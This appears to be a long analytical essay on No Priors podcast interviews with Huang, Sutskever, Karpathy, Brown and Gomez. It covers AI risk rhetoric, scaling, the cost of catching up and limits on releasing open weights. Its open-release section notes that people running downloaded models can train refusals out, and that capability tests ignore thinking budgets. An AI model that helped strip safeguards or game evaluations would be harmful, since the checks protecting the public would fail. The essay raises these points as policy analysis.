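PC Gamer gave the fairest account of the dispute. It put Huang's concession that critics say "a lot of very sensible things" under its headline, and reported that he didn't know their motives. Huang never said which things he found sensible, and neither host asked. Like the other reports, PC Gamer's left out his argument that safety begins with performance and his idea of AIs watching each other, so readers learned little about how he would prevent a disaster.

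Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026), a summary of the Business Insider article, drew about a hundred comments. Many accused Huang of protecting his income. In a better exchange, one reader objected that calling an argument science fiction is a way to avoid answering it. Another replied that estimates of doom have no objective basis either. A third thought the history of what people have done to species that got in their way provided a basis. That is only an analogy, but it gives a reason for the fear, and no one offered Huang such a reason to answer in the No Priors interview.

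Shapira complained similarly that nobody in the interview mentioned what the "well-respected" people had warned about. Amodei had already answered part of the charge in July 2025, when he told the Big Technology podcast that he gets "very angry when people call me a doomer". He also denied wanting to control the AI industry, according to Fortune (2025).

### Later statements by Huang and the labs

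Huang has become harsher about the people giving warnings. In March 2026 he said "Warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). By September he was telling CBS News that those who predict the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". In the same answer, as Hong quotes it, he said he didn't know their motives.

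He also put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero. A few days earlier, at the All-In Summit in California, he had dismissed estimates such as a 10 percent risk of extinction as made up, because nobody has good enough evidence to calculate them. That objection also applies to his own estimate of zero.

Huang has moved closer to his opponents on policy. 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (2026), a Chinese article on the summit, reports that he suggested having several independent bodies assess AI developers, on the model of financial auditors. The article says the labs with a lot of computing power are the ones that can create serious risks. Audits of those labs would look much like Amodei's proposal. Huang still wants governments to apply existing law before they write new rules, and he told CBS that the labs were really asking "to be relieved of the laws we do have". He may have meant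 antitrust law. The Associated Press reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (September 2026) that Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety.

The labs' leaders have gone further since then. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate ("OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get", The Next Web, November 2026). Such limits would be a poor way to suffocate startups, because they would bind OpenAI long before they affected a startup. They could still protect the leading labs from each other, since a company in front has less to fear from rivals that have also agreed to slow down.

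## Where the guests part on scaling and open weights

No Priors guests disagree about how quickly rivals can catch up with a leading lab, partly because they disagree about scaling. The richest companies should pull ahead if more computing power keeps making models better; otherwise, their rivals should catch up. Guests also disagree about whether it's good when the companies catching up let anyone download their models.

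### Did progress level off?

Aidan Gomez came on No Priors in November 2024, when many people in the industry thought progress was slowing. As an intern at Google, he had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. He now runs Cohere, which sells models to businesses. About four minutes of his episode, *Model Plateaus and Enterprise AI Adoption with Cohere's Aidan Gomez*, cover the "key drivers behind the flattening curve of model improvements", a heading that presupposes the flattening. Another four cover which companies should do their own pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

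Cohere could never outspend Google, whose researcher Oriol Vinyals had discussed the Gemini models on the show that August. A plateau in scaling would have suited Cohere because Google's extra spending would then have done little to improve its models.

Andrej Karpathy was interested in making small models perform well. His September 2024 No Priors interview, *The Road to Autonomous Intelligence with Andrej Karpathy*, has chapters on this and on the bottlenecks of AI progress. In March 2026 he said on the podcast that a much smaller model could keep a core of general competence and specialise in one job, much as some animals have an overdeveloped visual cortex. He admitted that labs had done little of this so far.

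The plateau didn't last, partly because developers found they could also use computing power to let a model think for longer before it answers. Noam Brown of OpenAI, who helped pioneer this "test-time compute", argues in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that the usual way of reporting scores hides its effect.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its published scores were only a few points above GPT-5.4's on some tests, and for a few hours people doubted that it was much better. Brown says the gap was small because GPT-5.4 had thought for much longer to get its scores. With a reasonable set-up, current models can keep improving for weeks, so it is no longer practical to let each model think until it stops improving, as it was in 2022. Brown wants developers to fix a budget in money, time or tokens, or to plot the score against the amount of thinking. He says researchers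 at other labs agree with him but still publish the usual table because everyone expects it.

The omission also makes cheating easy. Suppose a model solves 40 percent of a test's problems. If someone runs it five times on each problem and a perfect judge picks the best answer, the score rises to 92 percent, provided the attempts are independent. The model is no better, and the new score took five times as much compute.

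Brown says more thinking helps models with some problems more than others. It won't help a model recall a fact it doesn't know, just as a person who doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born won't remember by thinking about it for a week. It helps a lot with a sudoku, because anyone who keeps trying numbers will eventually solve it. Research was somewhere in between. The models made the poker algorithms from Brown's doctorate about a thousand times faster, but they couldn't invent a better algorithm however long he gave them. They had been getting a little better at this with each release, though, and he wouldn't be surprised if they suddenly became good enough to be useful, as had happened in programming and mathematics.

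### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever gave Patel a different reason to doubt scaling in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. From 2012 to 2020, he said, researchers tinkered and looked for interesting results. From 2020 to 2025 they had a recipe for improving models, which was to put more data and computing power into a bigger network. Companies loved this because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But the supply of data is finite, and with computers already so big, he didn't believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

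Sutskever's deeper worry was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A student who does well after only 100 hours, he said, is likely to have the better career. Karpathy made a similar complaint on No Priors four months later. Models could work for hours on a programming task, he said, but when he asked for a joke, they still gave the one they usually told three or four years earlier: scientists don't trust atoms because they make everything up. He thinks labs improve whatever they can check automatically, and nobody has an automatic check for jokes.

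Brown's comments on No Priors seven months later don't settle the matter. He said GPT-5.5 got more out of the same amount of thinking than its predecessor, which looks like a gain from research, though he didn't say how OpenAI achieved it. But he also cited tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models were still improving after 100 million tokens, which is a different kind of scaling.

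Even if Sutskever is right, smaller companies may not gain much. A lab may test a thousand ideas on small models before training one large model using the best ones, in which case most of its computing goes into those tests. An age of research could therefore favour rich companies as much as an age of scaling did. When Guo raised Sutskever's phrase with Jensen Huang in January 2026, she said she thought both were happening. She said that having 100,000 chips instead of 200,000 matters if a company is competing with the leaders on the same approach, but that people from the top labs now had very different ideas about how to make progress.

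### Can latecomers keep up?

Huang told No Priors that a developer who is a year or even six months behind can "really stay close", because the cost of reaching a given level of AI drops by well over ten times a year. He also thought that some of the talk about enormous costs was meant to scare competitors out of the market.

His figures don't quite fit together. He said he wouldn't be surprised if the cost of generating text fell a billionfold in ten years, or about eightfold a year. He put the gain from hardware at five to ten times a year and at 100,000 to a million times over a decade, but the decade range implies only three to four times a year. For training, which a latecomer has to pay for, he seems to have mentioned both two or three times a year and ten times a year. Gil was also talking about use when he said that running a model as good as GPT-4 had become more than a hundred times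 cheaper in 2024.

The rate makes a big difference. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion to train a model. The table shows what an equally good model would cost to train later, at three different rates.

| Yearly fall in cost | 3 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $562 million | $316 million | $100 million |
| Sixfold | $639 million | $408 million | $167 million |
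| Threefold | $760 million | $577 million | $333 million |

At Huang's rate, a developer who waits a year pays far less than the original price, but one who waits only three months still pays more than half of it.

Gil countered that the leaders could spend their savings on models ten or a hundred times larger, and others couldn't keep up. Huang answered with mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, so a model can grow tenfold without needing ten times the computing. But the leaders can use this technique too, so a company with ten times the money would still be ten times ahead.

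Huang's arithmetic supports only the claim that a latecomer can stay a fixed time behind. Whether that is close depends on how much models improve in that time. Six months would hardly matter during a plateau. In June 2026, Brown said OpenAI was releasing a new model every two or three months, so a developer six months behind would be missing two or three releases.

Huang made a stronger case about ideas. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes its methods as well as its weights, and he said its paper was probably the most important one that most Silicon Valley researchers had read in a couple of years. A latecomer who can read about a method doesn't have to repeat the research that produced it. But someone has to publish the method first, and Huang and the hosts agreed that DeepSeek's was the first open work in years that felt like it was at the frontier.

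A latecomer can also specialise rather than compete with the leaders on everything. Huang expects labs to do this, and Guo pointed out that programming tools, which investors once thought a small market, had produced the first AI application business with a billion dollars in yearly revenue. Misha Laskin's Reflection AI had chosen such a speciality by July 2025, when he came on the show to discuss Asimov, an agent that answers engineers' questions about their company's code.

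Karpathy built AutoResearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small model and keeps the changes that work. In No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, he imagines volunteers doing this together over the internet and says they might even "run circles around" the big labs. Finding an improvement could take 10,000 attempts, but checking it would take only one training run.

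That is true for small models, but for a frontier model, the one run that proves an idea works could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which volunteers don't have. The labs can also use the same method, and Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's prediction that all of them will. It also notes that his own system only had to adjust 630 lines of code.

If AI does start to improve itself, the leading lab might suddenly get too far ahead for rivals to catch up, but Brown doesn't expect this to happen overnight. The models do their best work only when they think for a long time, so each step towards a better model takes time, whatever the budget. His own evidence weakens this argument a little, because GPT-5.5 needed much less thinking than its predecessor, and a few more gains like that would shorten each step. Still, the fast progress he describes would be gradual enough for rivals to at least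 see it coming.

### Where open release should stop

Sutskever spent about six minutes of his November 2023 No Priors interview on the role and limits of open source. He had explained his position at Stanford that April, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He favoured open release while models are fairly weak, because it stops power from concentrating in the few companies that build them. He said models will at some point become so capable that releasing them would be "obviously irresponsible". His example was an AI that could, if asked, set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including doing the paperwork, renting the space and hiring the technicians.

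The interviewer asked whether safety was why OpenAI had stopped publishing its models. Sutskever said that the reason for now was competition, and that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason. His candid answer gives outsiders grounds for suspicion whenever a lab says it is keeping a model closed for safety.

Huang told No Priors that startups, universities and hundred-year-old industrial companies need open models because they can't afford to train their own from scratch. An open model gives them basic knowledge and reasoning that they can adapt to their own work, and he said they would be "suffocated" without it. He didn't object to the leading labs keeping their models closed, which he called a business decision. But he asked policymakers not to damage open source, whatever else they do.

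Nvidia benefits if thousands of companies run their own models, since they all need chips. The argument for open weights is still a good one, but it is weaker where it relies on the comparison with the open-source software that runs Android phones and data centres. Programmers can read that software line by line and send out a repair when they find a fault, but nobody can read a model's weights this way, and a developer can't make people install a safer version.

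Sutskever would have no reason to object to most of Huang's examples. A manufacturer that wants to inspect parts doesn't need an AI that can staff a laboratory. They disagree about the most capable models, because Huang's argument includes no point at which release should stop. Guo came close to asking him for one when she mentioned the view that America can't give away its "crown jewel" to other countries. He replied that God AI was nowhere near, but the kind of AI Sutskever described wouldn't have to be all-knowing to build and staff a laboratory.

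In March 2026, Karpathy thought open models should exist but stay a little behind closed ones. He estimated that the gap was six to eight months, down from eighteen. He compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that most computers run on, but added that Linux never needed this much capital. He expected open models to take over ordinary tasks while people paid the labs for "Nobel Prize kind of work". He distrusted centralised power, which he said has a "very poor track record", and also wanted more frontier labs. He thought the industry had ended up in a good spot "by accident".

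Karpathy was an independent researcher when he said this. In the same interview he told Guo that people inside the labs have a huge financial stake and feel pressure about what they should say. He has since joined Anthropic, which does not release Claude's weights.

His estimate of six to eight months seems to compare open models with publicly available closed ones. Labs also have better models that they haven't released, so the full gap is wider. Brown's warnings about benchmarks also apply to this estimate. A developer can tune a model to well-known tests, and a comparison that ignores thinking time may make either side look better than it is.

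Even so, a lag of that length supports Huang's economic case. A hospital can run a model on its own machines, keep patient records there, and still have one about as good as the best model of six or eight months earlier. A startup can build on open weights without worrying that its supplier will raise the price or launch a competing product.

A short lag is a problem for Karpathy's compromise, though. Sutskever's limit depends on what a model can do, while Karpathy's depends on how far it trails the best models. If open models always trail closed ones by eight months, then eight months after a closed model can build Sutskever's laboratory, anybody can download a model that can do the same. A lab can watch for misuse of its own model, close accounts and make the model refuse dangerous requests. It can't monitor or cut off somebody who runs a downloaded copy, and that person can train the refusals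 out.

The value of the delay depends on the danger. In six months, a software company can use a closed model to find and fix flaws in its products before attackers have an equally good open model. Hospitals with old machines may not install the fixes in time. Six months may also not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new disease.

Brown also pointed out that labs test new models for dangerous abilities, but most of their policies don't specify how much thinking the model should get during the test. He called this "a bit of an inconvenient truth". A model with a budget of $10 million can do far more than the same model with $10. Brown took no position on whether labs should release models anyway. He said nobody knows the full ability of any current model, because the next one comes out before anyone has pushed the current one to its limit.

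Brown gave an example of an ability that GPT-5.5 had had since its release without anyone knowing. In the spring of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. People then found that GPT-5.5, which was already public, could also disprove it if they asked it for a list of approaches and made it pursue the promising ones. Brown guessed that automating this would cost between $1,000 and $100,000.

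A disproof does no harm. If the hidden ability had been dangerous, OpenAI could have restricted GPT-5.5 as soon as it found out, but the developer of an open model can't withdraw it after release. The expense would keep most people from using such an ability at first, but Brown says the cost of a result like this one can fall ten- or a hundredfold with each new model. At the tenfold rate, a $100,000 attack might cost $1,000 two releases later.

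Sutskever's limit also works only if everyone who can build such a model respects it. On No Priors in January 2026, Gil pointed out to Huang that some of the highest-scoring open models were Chinese. In June, on Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk*, Gomez discussed why people underestimate Chinese models. An American ban on releasing weights would take American models away from startups, but attackers could still download Chinese ones.
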